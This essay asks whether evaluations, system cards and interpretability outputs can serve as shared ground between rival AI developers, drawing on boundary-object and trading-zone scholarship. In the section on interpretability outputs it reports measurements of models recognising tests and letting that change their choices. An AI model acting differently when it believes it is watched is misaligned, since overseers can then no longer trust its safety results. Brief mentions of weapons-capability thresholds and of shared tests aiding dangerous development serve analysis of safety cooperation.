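# Can interpretability artifacts serve as shared ground between rival AI developers?

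## Rival AI developers and the artifacts they might share

Before companies release advanced AI models, their staff test what the models can do and write up the risks. Some also do interpretability research, which examines the activity inside a model while it works. Most of this evidence stays inside the company that gathered it. Two rival companies would each benefit if the other were more careful, since a disaster with one company's model could hurt people everywhere and would probably bring tighter regulation of both. But neither wants to lose customers to the other, and if they are in rival countries, neither government wants the other's military to benefit. An *artifact* is a technical product that one company could share with another, such as a test, an analysis of a model's insides, a document, a dataset, an instrument or a tool. Could sharing an artifact make the receiver more careful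 without giving away the advantage that the sender wants to keep?

Something close to this happened on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest American developers, published a joint statement, which Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called rare. According to Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, their researchers were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They also moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography with newer standards based on different mathematics, from several years out to the first half of 2027.

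This case was easy in one respect, because neither company gains much if attackers can get into the other's servers, and both lose if a third party finds the same weaknesses and keeps quiet. The two companies made this point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." It is harder for a company to share evidence that its own model misbehaves, because that is evidence about its product.

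### The rivals in late 2026

Two developers are rivals if at least some of one's gains are losses for the other. In the United States, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the competition at the frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though SpaceX's xAI also builds its own models. The Chinese field is much more crowded. It includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and Gul says its members compete as ferociously with one another as with anyone overseas.

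Many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and study it fully. In July 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure (闫, 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). The leading American companies mostly keep their weights to themselves. Chinese open-weight models are only four months behind theirs, according to a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

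The United States and China are rivals as well. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes American policy as a bet on frontier models that could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

### Evaluations, cards and interpretability outputs

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, developers of frontier models routinely test whether a model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives two thresholds for this ability. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new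 weapons. Anthropic's staff judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed the first threshold but not the second, and they released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Anthropic therefore tested its own model and was the first to see the result, which directly affected what it could release. Researchers at METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models, also examined how far the same model could automate AI research, and their findings agreed with Anthropic's.

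In a *model card*, a developer reports a model's uses, test results, risks and safeguards. For frontier models, developers write a longer version called a *system card*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released that September, covers a typical range of topics, including weapons, hacking, child safety, election integrity, even-handedness on political questions, and planning covert influence operations in a simulation. Some of the results are unflattering. For example, when testers ran the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

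Anyone, including competitors, can read a card once it is public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is among the most persistent readers, and has worked through so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new in each. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) follows the card for Anthropic's November models almost section by section, and in one heading he accuses the company of gaslighting its readers about a risk from autonomous models.

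An *interpretability output* is a result about a model's internal workings. Examples include a labelled *feature*, which is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning; a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads some property off that activity; and a traced *circuit*, which is a path through which one part of the activity influences another. At present, developers often share such results with outsiders in system cards. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic measured how often the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. An investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant that the readouts showed no sign of test awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was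 weak or that the awareness was present but not linked to the model's behavior. Scores of 6 or higher meant that the readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique by an outside reader, reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In it, cheema finds the card's wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete, but the larger complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in direction or in size. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much to discount a model's good result on a safety test. Although outsiders like cheema can dispute the description, they cannot rerun the measurement because it requires access to the model's internals. With an open-weight model such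 as Kimi K3, anyone with enough hardware could at least try to make the measurement.

### Differences of viewpoint and differences of interest

Suppose researchers at Google read the 43% figure. They may be unsure whether "test awareness" in Anthropic's readouts is what their own tools would detect, or whether a score of 6 deserves the weight Anthropic gives it. This is a difference of *viewpoint*, because the parties understand the same thing differently. They also have a difference of *interest*, in which one party gains if the other loses. Google sells models to some of the same customers, so an embarrassing number in Anthropic's card is useful to Google's sales staff, and Anthropic's staff know this when they decide what to publish.

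The management scholar Paul Carlile built a similar distinction into a theory of how groups of specialists share knowledge. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes three kinds of boundary between such groups, each harder to cross than the last. At a *syntactic* boundary, both sides already have a common language, such as a price or a technical specification, and one side can simply transfer what it knows. The boundary becomes *semantic* when something new comes along and the old words no longer mean the same to everyone. People may disagree about what "price" includes, for example, and they have to translate. At a *pragmatic* boundary, they also want different things, so explaining themselves better is no longer enough. They have to bring the conflict into the open, look at the trade-offs and find a common interest. The levels are nested, so people who have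 found a common interest still need the common meaning and the common language.

*The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (Carlile, 2004) traces these boundaries through the market for passenger jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began to sell engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them. It now needed engines that were easy to service, so it brought maintenance workers into contact with design engineers and let them press for design changes. This was a pragmatic boundary, and General Electric could cross it because it employed both groups. It could change the teams, the working methods and who had the power to object. No one can reorganise OpenAI and Google in that way. A government can do part of this for companies under its law by making some kinds of caution compulsory for all of them, but no one has that authority over the United States and China.

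Most of what historians and sociologists of science have written about cooperation without agreement concerns groups with different viewpoints. The founding case, in Star and Griesemer's *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, is a zoology museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Amateur collectors, professional biologists and administrators all dealt with the same specimens, but a dead bird meant something different to an amateur than to a biologist. Star and Griesemer set out to explain how such groups managed the tension between "divergent viewpoints" and the need for findings that hold generally, and they called the things the groups shared *boundary objects*. The historian Peter Galison described *trading zones* in physics, where groups with different beliefs exchange results under local rules. The physicists and engineers who developed radar understood its circuits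 in different terms, but they all wanted the radar to work.

Studies of cooperation probably have a selection effect, because scholars choose cases where people already have a reason to cooperate. The collector lost nothing when the zoologist learned something from the collector's bird. Two bird dealers who hid their best specimens from each other would be more like AI companies, but they would have been a poorer subject for a study of cooperation.

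Rival developers face both obstacles, and a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Joint workshops and common definitions might well lead researchers at two companies to interpret a finding the same way. But each company would then also know what the finding is worth, and may guard the next one more closely.

Rivals usually have some interests in common, however. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why hostile states have cooperated on strategic technology. Some risks are too large for one state to manage alone. Some arrangements make the other side more predictable, as with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed type. Some projects cost too much for one country.

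In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental war would have been as bad for the United States as for the Soviet Union, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A developer considering whether to share an artifact with a rival likewise weighs what it expects to gain from the rival's greater caution against what it expects to lose through everything else the rival learns. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the gain was large and the loss small. For a method of getting the best possible performance out of a model during a dangerous-capability test, the loss may be large, since the same method could improve the rival's product.

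### Coordination, collaboration and the test of success

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of *cooperation*. In *coordination*, the looser form, several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on common goals, which each then pursues independently and in parallel. In *collaboration*, the closer form, they pursue the goals jointly. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars define these terms differently.

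Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed that they meant to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did not undertake any joint work. For collaboration, they cite a joint exercise in safety research and testing by the British and American AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies.

Those two governments are close allies, so the exercise is weak evidence about rivals. Coordination requires much less of real adversaries than collaboration does. In November 2024, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and each country could honour this within its own chain of command. The joint statement on cryptography is also mostly coordination, since Anthropic and OpenAI wrote it together but each is replacing its own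 systems. Adversaries can also collaborate, as the American and Russian space agencies do on the International Space Station.

Neither form is worth much unless the artifact changes what at least one rival does. It is not enough for both to have read it. A company might postpone a release, add a safeguard, or run a test it would not otherwise have run. The jet engine makers show that a company can know something without fully acting on it. Pratt & Whitney, which had dominated the market, saw that servicing had become important and bought service companies, but it did not change its engines or its organisation to match. Carlile reports that it made money servicing General Electric's engines and in most cases lost money servicing its own.

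The cryptography case does not clearly meet this standard. Both companies quickly changed their plans, but each had found weaknesses on its own, and the government was urging everyone to move. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact timelines of discovery, an outsider cannot tell whether either company's findings influenced the other. The weapons evaluation of Mythos 5.1 informed a decision about safeguards, but Anthropic made that decision itself and could have done so without any competitors. If a company held back a risky release because it knew that rivals would read the card, the sharing itself would have changed what the company did, even though the company affected was the one that made the artifact.

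It also matters whether the change makes a rival more or less cautious. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a quantitative test for a dangerous capability can guide someone trying to build a model with that capability. A rival that used a shared test this way would have changed what it does, but it would be less cautious, when the developer that shared the test had hoped to make it more so.

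## How a shared object can serve people who disagree about it

A developer that shares a safety test cannot control what a rival does with it. The people who shared specimens at Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology had a milder version of this problem, but the arrangement suited almost everybody for three decades. Star and Griesemer wrote that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work," rejecting the common belief that scientists cooperate because nature forces a consensus on them.

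### The museum and its people

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908. She was a serious amateur naturalist who contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She saw California's animals disappearing as settlement spread and wanted a proper record of them. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions. In return, she hired and fired the staff and approved their expenses in minute detail, which is more control than a donor could easily get today. She read some evolutionary theory but was not much concerned with what the specimens might prove about it.

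It did concern Joseph Grinnell, whom she chose as director. Darwin had argued that natural selection adapts animals to their surroundings, but had said little about how the surroundings themselves change. Grinnell wanted a theory in which the changing environment drives selection. He needed to know which species lived together in a given place, at what season and time of day, and how that changed over tens or hundreds of years. He could never have collected all this information himself. He also had ambitions for the institution, and told Alexander in a 1907 letter that they should establish "a center of authority on this coast".

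The amateur collectors often belonged to clubs such as the Cooper Ornithological Club. They enjoyed the expeditions, cared about conservation and hoped to contribute to real science. Backwoods trappers mostly wanted money. In 1911 Alexander complained that two skulls from a trapper named Knowles were broken, because it was nearly impossible to stop a trapper from hitting an animal on the head. The extra care she demanded in skinning also annoyed him.

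The University of California, meanwhile, was trying to catch up with the older eastern universities. Its administrators were glad to have a museum that brought prestige, as long as Alexander paid for it. She took offence when the university's president praised her work in terms of what it had cost. Grinnell told her that such men "don't know any better", so she shouldn't mind.

### From the trap to the theory

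Someone first had to trap the specimens that all these people used. One morning in March 1911, Louise Kellogg, Alexander's companion on many expeditions, found that two of her traps had lost their bait, probably to a civet and a raccoon, and that 21 traps in the grass had caught two voles. Collectors had to preserve each animal in the standard way so that anyone measuring it years later would know how its limbs were positioned. They also had to write down its colours, which usually fade.

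The label came next. Grinnell wanted everything from one expedition, including nests, eggs and road-kill, numbered in a single series, and he wanted the exact place of capture recorded with its altitude and county. He told collectors to "attend minutely to proper punctuation". The label mattered because, as a zoologist friend of Star and Griesemer's put it, a specimen without one is "just dead meat".

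The collector's field notebook held details that would not fit on the label, especially a description of the habitat. Grinnell asked for full notes even when the information seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need. In Berkeley, curators filed the specimens and records so that others could find them again. Grinnell considered a misfiled record lost, and he would not trust an ordinary clerk to write labels.

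Until this point everyone had worked with individual animals. The museum's biologists then listed the species and subspecies found in each locality, and for ecology these lists mattered more than the specimens. They used the lists to find groups of species that kept to one part of the area, and drew the limits of each group on a map. On other maps they drew lines for environmental conditions such as temperature and rainfall, then laid the two kinds of map over each other. Where the edge of a group's range closely followed an environmental line, that condition might well be what stopped the animals from spreading, and the biologists ranked the conditions by how closely the lines matched. Grinnell hoped to observe evolution in progress by repeating these comparisons over many years. He died in 1939, having only outlined his big book on the subject.

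Few of the people involved followed the work from start to finish. A trapper was finished when he had sold the skin. Many collectors had what they wanted once the animal was safely in the museum with a good label, and Alexander more or less did too. Only Grinnell and other professionals needed the maps.

### Fixed methods and flexible objects

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to two mechanisms, one of which is the *standardisation of methods*. Grinnell set rules for how people should collect, label and take notes, but left their reasons for doing so up to them. The rules were strict but simple, so an amateur who didn't know evolutionary theory, or disliked it, could still produce records that a professional could analyse. Disagreements about the theory seldom got in the way, because most of what collectors and biologists had to agree on was manual work.

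Grinnell could ask only so much of his collectors. They were already living in tents, outwitting animals and bribing farmers, and if the paperwork had spoiled the trip, they would have had little reason to go on. He seems to have judged this well. Several other American museums adopted his methods, and Berkeley was still teaching them when Star and Griesemer wrote about them in 1989.

The other mechanism is the *boundary object*, which each group can adapt to its own needs but which is stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing. It is loosely defined when the groups use it in common and becomes precise when one group works with it alone. Grinnell wrote his collecting rules deliberately, but according to Star and Griesemer, the boundary objects emerged as people worked together, without anyone engineering them. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum and did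 not think the list was complete.

A *repository* is an ordered and indexed pile of things, such as the museum's collection, that helps people who work with different units. A biologist studying a single subspecies of sparrow and one studying all the mammals of a valley can both take what they need from the drawers without discussing their purposes. An *ideal type*, such as the museum's descriptions of species, helps people who work at different levels of abstraction. No bird matches the description of its species in every detail, but the description is good enough for both a collector holding the bird and a theorist who may never see it.

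California was an object with *coincident boundaries*, meaning that everyone drew the same outline and filled it in differently. One member of the museum's staff described the policy as turning back at the Nevada border. Collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed shaded "life zones". People with different goals could therefore work separately and still refer to the same place. The outline also helped raise money, since conservationists, rich donors and a state university could all support saving California's nature.

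*Standardised forms* help people work together at a distance. Collectors filled in the same form for each animal wherever they caught it, so Grinnell could compare records from people who had never met. This type is hard to separate from the standardisation of methods, because the form is a large part of the method.

### Star's corrections

In *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, Huvila, Anderson and colleagues (2016) counted more than 6,300 Google Scholar citations of the original paper on boundary objects by April 2016. Scholars had by then applied the term to cancer, gender, water and musical scores, and others have since applied it to the documentation of AI datasets. Galison treats boundary objects as a limiting case of what happens in trading zones.

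People kept asking Star what was *not* a boundary object. In *some thoughts on boundary objects* (1997), a message to a mailing list, she agreed that the theory had become bloated. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), she pointed out that the original account had three parts, and that most users had taken only *interpretive flexibility*, the capacity of one object to mean different things to different groups. Almost anything has that capacity, so a definition based on it alone excludes very little.

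A shared object also fits the work people do with it. The collectors' form included localities because Grinnell needed them to draw his maps and someone in a camp could write them down. Finally, people move back and forth between a loose common version of the object and precise local ones. A biologist could talk to a conservation club about saving California, go back to the office to work on a map of life zones, and later return to the club with findings it could use. Star complained that readers confused this back-and-forth with mere flexibility of meaning.

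Her concept also applies only at certain scales. In the 1997 message she recommended it for arrangements that communities keep up over a reasonably long time. A sentence said once is too small, and world peace is too large. Huvila and colleagues report a similar restriction from her 2010 essay, that the groups must not be so large and varied that nothing fits them all, or so small and alike that they have no differences to bridge. By this standard the joint statement on cryptography from Anthropic and OpenAI is not a boundary object, because it is a single event. A series of system cards that competitors read and use over successive releases might become one.

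A shared object might or might not become a boundary object. Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and co-author, recalls in the preface to *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017), a German collection of her work, that for her the real question was *when* something is a boundary object. Huvila and colleagues describe a related distinction from management research, between objects that managers designate as bridges and objects that people in different groups actually find useful. Whether people find an object useful in this way depends on whether they have work to do together. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a guide to the concept, suggests that designers run into trouble when they concentrate on the object and neglect that work.

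A further difficulty is that successful shared objects come under pressure to be standardised. Samuel Moore quotes a passage from the 2010 essay in which Star observes that administrators and regulators try over time to control the movement between the loose and precise versions and to make them equivalent. Everyone then has to use one official version. Whatever does not fit is classed as "none of the above", and the people concerned develop new objects to get their work done. Administrators may then standardise those objects too.

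Star knew this problem from ordinary life. Bowker mentions her essay on being allergic to onions, which is partly about how standard restaurant routines don't accommodate the allergy, and says that "not elsewhere classified" was her favourite category. A regulator who turned system cards into a fixed form would have the same trouble with any risk the form had no box for.

### Who controls the object

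Critics have found this account too friendly. Huvila (2011), in *The politics of boundary objects*, examined the reports that archaeologists write about their investigations. Field archaeologists, heritage managers and land developers all use these reports, and their interests conflict. A developer who wants to build may read the same report as an official who wants to protect the site, and its writer has already decided what was worth recording. Huvila argues that such documents are a means of creating and maintaining *hegemony*, in which other groups have to accept one group's way of seeing things. On this view, a report can connect the groups while giving one of them authority over the rest.

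In *Innovation and Knowledge Sharing Across Professional Boundaries*, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) shifted attention from the shared object to the person who selects it. They studied *brokers*, who carry knowledge from one group to another, in two cases: one with two groups of IT professionals and the other with a network of healthcare professionals. They found that a broker may choose an object that keeps the groups in balance or one that helps to control what they do. Two cases cannot show how common either strategy is, but they do show that the choice of an object may not be neutral even when the object is useful to several groups.

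Grinnell fits this criticism well. He was the museum's *custodian*, the person who keeps a shared artifact, sets its rules and revises them. He decided which labels were good enough, and he built his own theories from what other people had collected. Star and Griesemer acknowledge a "managerial bias" in their account, which covers the director and the patron in much more detail than the collectors, partly because the university kept the director's and patron's papers in one archive. They also mention coercion and silencing as other ways of settling a conflict, and in a footnote they thank an anonymous referee for pointing out the limits of their cooperative model. Star came to think that the concept worked best for cooperative groups of roughly equal standing.

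Star and Griesemer were revising a theory by the sociologists Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, in which a scientist recruits allies, reinterprets their concerns to suit his own programme and becomes a gatekeeper they all have to go through. They objected that in Berkeley several people were trying to do this at the same time. Grinnell needed Alexander's approval for his expeditions, Alexander needed the university to house her museum, and the collectors could decline to take part, so each had to leave the others with something they valued.

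The museum case supports the claim that a protocol which merely imposes one group's vision on the rest is likely to fail when the others can leave. Star and Griesemer conclude that such protocols are "sure to fail", which is too strong, because many standards survive when somebody powerful enforces them. Competing AI companies and states can usually leave a voluntary arrangement. If one of them controlled the custodian, the others would probably stop contributing.

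### Without a common goal or payment

According to Star and Griesemer, the museum held together because many participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the rest, including the university's administrators, took part in exchange for money. Rival developers may have only a weak common goal, or none, and they may not be paid to share.

The trappers' work gives some idea of what payment alone can achieve. Alexander got her skins from Knowles, but the skulls that came with them were broken. This is one anecdote from an annoyed customer, but Grinnell had a similar preference. He was willing to buy good material if he could inspect it first, but he had more faith in a salaried field man who handed in everything he found. People who don't care about the purpose of the work tend to do the part that the buyer can check.

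Grinnell was less inclined to share when the museum had a competitor. The Biological Survey, a federal agency, was also charting the animals of the west. When the question arose in 1907 of who should write up a collection of Alaskan mammals, Grinnell granted that the Survey's people would be quicker, but he wanted the museum's own men to do it because the museum would then be "better able to tackle the next problem". According to a possibly apocryphal story, he and David Starr Jordan of Stanford also agreed that Stanford would have the fishes and Berkeley the birds and mammals. If the story is true, the two institutions avoided a rivalry by dividing the field, which also left them with less to share.

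The paper's clearest case of conflict comes from Mongolia. The explorer Roy Chapman Andrews reported that people there used fossils for geomancy, and also dissolved them in liquid and drank them. They guarded the fossil beds against visiting palaeontologists, who valued the same fossils for other reasons. The fossils had plenty of interpretive flexibility, but the two groups did not cooperate, because a fossil that had been dissolved and drunk could no longer be studied. By contrast, any number of people could use the same bird skin in a drawer in Berkeley. An AI safety test can also serve many people, since anyone can copy it, but if a company values the test partly because no one else has it, sharing it destroys that part of its value.

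Even without common goals or payment, a standardised form would make records from different groups comparable, but it would not make them true. Grinnell designed his system to catch careless work, such as sloppy preparation and vague localities. Most collectors had no reason to lie about where they had caught an animal, but if one had written a plausible false location on a label, it would have gone into the catalogue and from there onto the maps. Rivals sometimes have reasons to mislead each other, so they need checks against deception that the museum never had to develop.

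The parties also need a reason to take part. Star and Griesemer remark in passing that, short of war, even the United States government and the Mafia negotiate ordinary affairs where they share territory. A more practical example from their own material is the museum's swapping of animals with other museums and private collectors. Each side in a swap only has to want what it gets more than what it gives up, so the two can trade without sharing a purpose or paying any money.

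## How physicists traded results without sharing a theory

Peter Galison thought that much of twentieth-century physics held together because people who did not share a theory could still make exchanges, as the museums did with their swaps. He came to this idea, the trading zone, after getting stuck on a problem.

Physicists worked together better than their divisions would suggest. Galison's *Trading Zone* describes three groups (theorists, experimenters and instrument makers), each with its own journals and conferences. Many graduate schools admitted students as either theorists or experimenters, and few switched later. The groups also had different standards of proof. A theorist might be sure that a particle existed because the theory failed without it, while an experimenter might see it as a curious hypothesis to test on the next run of the data.

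The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists with different basic theories cannot fully translate each other's claims, because words such as "mass" change meaning from one theory to the next. Kuhn was writing about scientists before and after a revolution, but by his criteria, theorists and experimenters working in the same year were also separate communities. Galison's account therefore multiplied the failures of communication it should have explained. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls that he wanted a picture of layered strength, like a New England stone wall, but got "fragile, delaminating plywood".

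Physicists regularly compared results across these divides. In the early 1900s, several theorists had incompatible ideas of the electron's mass. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both believed that it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, but Abraham's electron was a rigid sphere and Lorentz's flattened as it moved. Albert Einstein set aside the electron's make-up and started from clocks and rulers. All three nevertheless accepted that they could test their theories against each other by measuring how a magnet bent a beam of fast electrons. When some early results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning that he had run out of ideas. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he still calculated what his own theory predicted for the experiment.

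### Thin descriptions and contact languages

Galison found an answer in anthropology. In one valley in Colombia, some peasants secretly baptised money. A godparent-to-be hid a peso note in one hand while the priest baptised the child, and the peasants believed that the note received the baptism instead. They also believed that if the owner quietly called the note's name three times while spending it, it would return with other notes. The owner could still buy eggs with that note at a landowner's shop, because buyer and seller could agree on the price of eggs without agreeing on what money was.

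In such a trade, the two sides share a *thin description* of the object, which leaves out most of what it means to either of them. A theorist and an experimenter can agree that a photograph of particle tracks shows a neutrino hitting an electron, even if they disagree about what an electron is. The agreement is also local, in that it covers this photograph, or this type of circuit, and may not extend to the next one.

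People who regularly trade with each other develop a language for it. In *Material Culture, Theoretical Culture, and Delocalization*, Galison (2005) takes three terms from linguistics. A *jargon* is a few isolated words. A *pidgin* has enough structure for more complex exchanges, but a smaller vocabulary and more regular grammar than the languages it comes from. A *creole* is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea, for example, used a simplified form of their language to trade pots and sea products for game. Under British rule, the colonial police, many of whom were not native speakers, adopted and expanded it.

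In 1964 the physicists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell published something close to a pidgin for particle physics. They had planned one textbook on quantum field theory but ended up writing two. The first, for experimenters, consists largely of rules for calculating how likely a process is by drawing certain diagrams, turning each part of a diagram into a mathematical factor, and integrating. The second, for theorists, supplies the proofs. The central symbol describes a single particle in the first book and a field that can create and destroy particles in the second. Readers of either book can still agree on how to calculate the way an electron scatters off a positron.

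Biochemistry has become a creole, since students can now train in it from the start. Other contact languages die out, as some Korean-English pidgins did when the Korean War ended. Nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build a field called "neutronics" after 1945, but it never developed far. Galison mentions a conjecture, which he calls frankly speculative, that a pidgin lasts better when three or more groups use it, because no single group can then absorb it into its own language. If so, a vocabulary used by three AI developers would be more likely to last than one used by only two.

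### Radar and the equivalent circuit

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded in late 1940 to develop microwave radar, began with physicists and engineers in one room. Each part of the radar set had its own area, and a former sound engineer from Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer worked beside a physicist from Yale in the display corner. One of the physicists argued that seminars and reports were no substitute for working in the same room, because the seminars lacked detail and people didn't read the reports. By the end of the war the laboratory employed 3,900 people.

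The engineers' usual methods failed for microwaves because the wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component, so the energy radiates away. Radar builders instead sent microwaves through hollow metal pipes called *waveguides*. The physicists could describe the field inside a pipe with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. But the field became extremely complicated wherever the pipe changed shape, and an engineer designing a radar set could not solve the equations again for every joint.

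Engineers already had a way to include a complicated part, such as a loudspeaker, in a calculation. They ignored how it produced sound and replaced it with an *equivalent circuit*, a simple arrangement of electrical components that gives the same output for the same input. The theorist Julian Schwinger and his group at the laboratory learned to do this for waveguides. They worked out what came out of a joint for a given input, measured well away from the joint, and then found a circuit that behaved the same way. Engineers could then use the circuit without calculating the field. Galison stresses that this was not a translation, because neither side had the result beforehand. The physicists had never done such calculations, and the engineers' familiar notions of voltage and resistance did not carry over simply to microwaves.

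After the war Schwinger returned to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Physicists had been stuck on it since the 1930s because calculations beyond a first approximation gave infinite answers. In 1947 Schwinger treated the problem much as he had treated the joint in the pipe. Nobody could calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies, so he used a few parameters to represent those details and calculated only what an experimenter could measure, such as the electron's magnetism, a procedure called *renormalisation*. He later wrote that the waveguide work had taught him to isolate "those inner structural aspects that are not probed" in a given experiment. His recollection isn't conclusive, but Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in Japan and reformulated the same theory, also said that the radar work had been important to it.

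### A number that both sides could compute

The radar workers had years to build a common language. Around 1990, two groups of theorists started with a single number.

Geometers had long tried to count the curves that lie on a *quintic threefold*, a shape given by one equation of degree five. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Schubert found that it contains 2,875 straight lines, which are curves of degree one. The count for degree two, 609,250, came only in the 1980s. Galison credits it to Joe Harris, but the mathematician David Morrison and the physicist Philip Candelas, who were closer to the work, credit Sheldon Katz.

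Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa and two colleagues came to the same question from string theory, in which space has six extra dimensions curled up into a shape such as the quintic. Physicists had noticed that these shapes seemed to come in *mirror pairs* that produce the same physics. One physical quantity depends on the number of curves on the quintic. It is very hard to calculate on the quintic but much easier on its mirror, so the four calculated it there and worked back to the number of curves.

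Morrison, in *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, explains the arithmetic for mathematicians. The calculation gives a series of whole numbers. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the counts for degrees one, two and three, then after an initial 5 the series should run:

- *n*₁ = 2,875
- 2³*n*₂ + *n*₁ = 4,876,875
- 3³*n*₃ + *n*₁ = 8,564,575,000

The first line matches Schubert's result. Subtracting 2,875 from the second number and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, the known count for degree two. The third line gives *n*₃ = 317,206,375. The physicists had derived the formula only roughly, from assumptions they could not prove. They were persuaded most by the fact that the divisions kept giving whole numbers, even though the divisor grew at every step.

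Meanwhile, two Norwegian geometers, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were counting the degree-three curves by their own methods. This was much harder than counting degree-two curves because their construction also had to cover degenerate curves, as *Mathematical Aspects of Mirror Symmetry* explains. Using a computer, they got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure.

In SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), an interview by a mathematical institute in Sydney, Candelas recalls that the geometers trusted Ellingsrud and Strømme, whose method they understood in principle, while the physicists trusted the string calculation. After about a year, an elementary mistake turned up in one of the Norwegians' computer programs. Once it was corrected, they got the physicists' number, 317,206,375, and another geometer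 announced "Physics wins" in an email.

The number could settle the matter because both sides wanted the same quantity and could compute it independently. Their agreement on degrees one and two made it likely that they were counting the same things. But the physicists already knew those two answers and might have unintentionally fitted their assumptions to them. Nobody knew the degree-three answer in advance. When the results clashed, somebody had to be wrong, though it wasn't clear who. The Norwegians could then check their own program without learning any string theory. Two unrelated methods are very unlikely to produce the same nine digits by accident.

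Candelas describes an exchange of even less information. Two teams were compiling lists of shapes for use in string theory, and both announced on the same day that they had finished, one with 7,555 entries and the other with 7,554. They told each other only these totals, and by the end of the day the team with the shorter list had found its missing entry. The teams would have learned less from equal totals, since two lists of the same length can have different entries.

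Galison calls the degree-three count the smallest trading zone imaginable. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, but the two sides still disagreed about what the result proved. *Cultural adaptation in mathematics and physics* describes the general difficulty, which is that physicists accept a conclusion from a plausible argument as a result, whereas mathematicians call it a conjecture and ask for a proof. There was also a dispute about what such successes imply about the physical world, and people who accept the count of 317,206,375 can take either side. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, defends the view that these successes are evidence for string theory, but thinks that it can escape the serious objections only by accepting serious philosophical drawbacks.

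### Money, power and the limits of the idea

Some critics object to Galison's word "trade" because it suggests a market where everyone calculates their own profit. Galison replies that people also exchange gifts and favours, and that money itself means different things to different people, as the baptised peso shows. His idea requires only that two parties agree to an exchange.

Trade also suggests a voluntary deal between equals, but many scientific partners are far from equal. Galison responds with the example of radar. Before the war, radio engineers had much less prestige than theoretical physicists, and the physicists controlled the radar programme. Yet the engineers' way of reasoning became part of the most abstract theory in physics. He suspects that the physicists supplied most of the terms and the engineers the methods of calculation, much as the weaker group in a pidgin often supplies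 the grammar. This reply works for radar because the physicists could not have built the equipment alone, but it is less convincing when nobody needs the weaker party's help.

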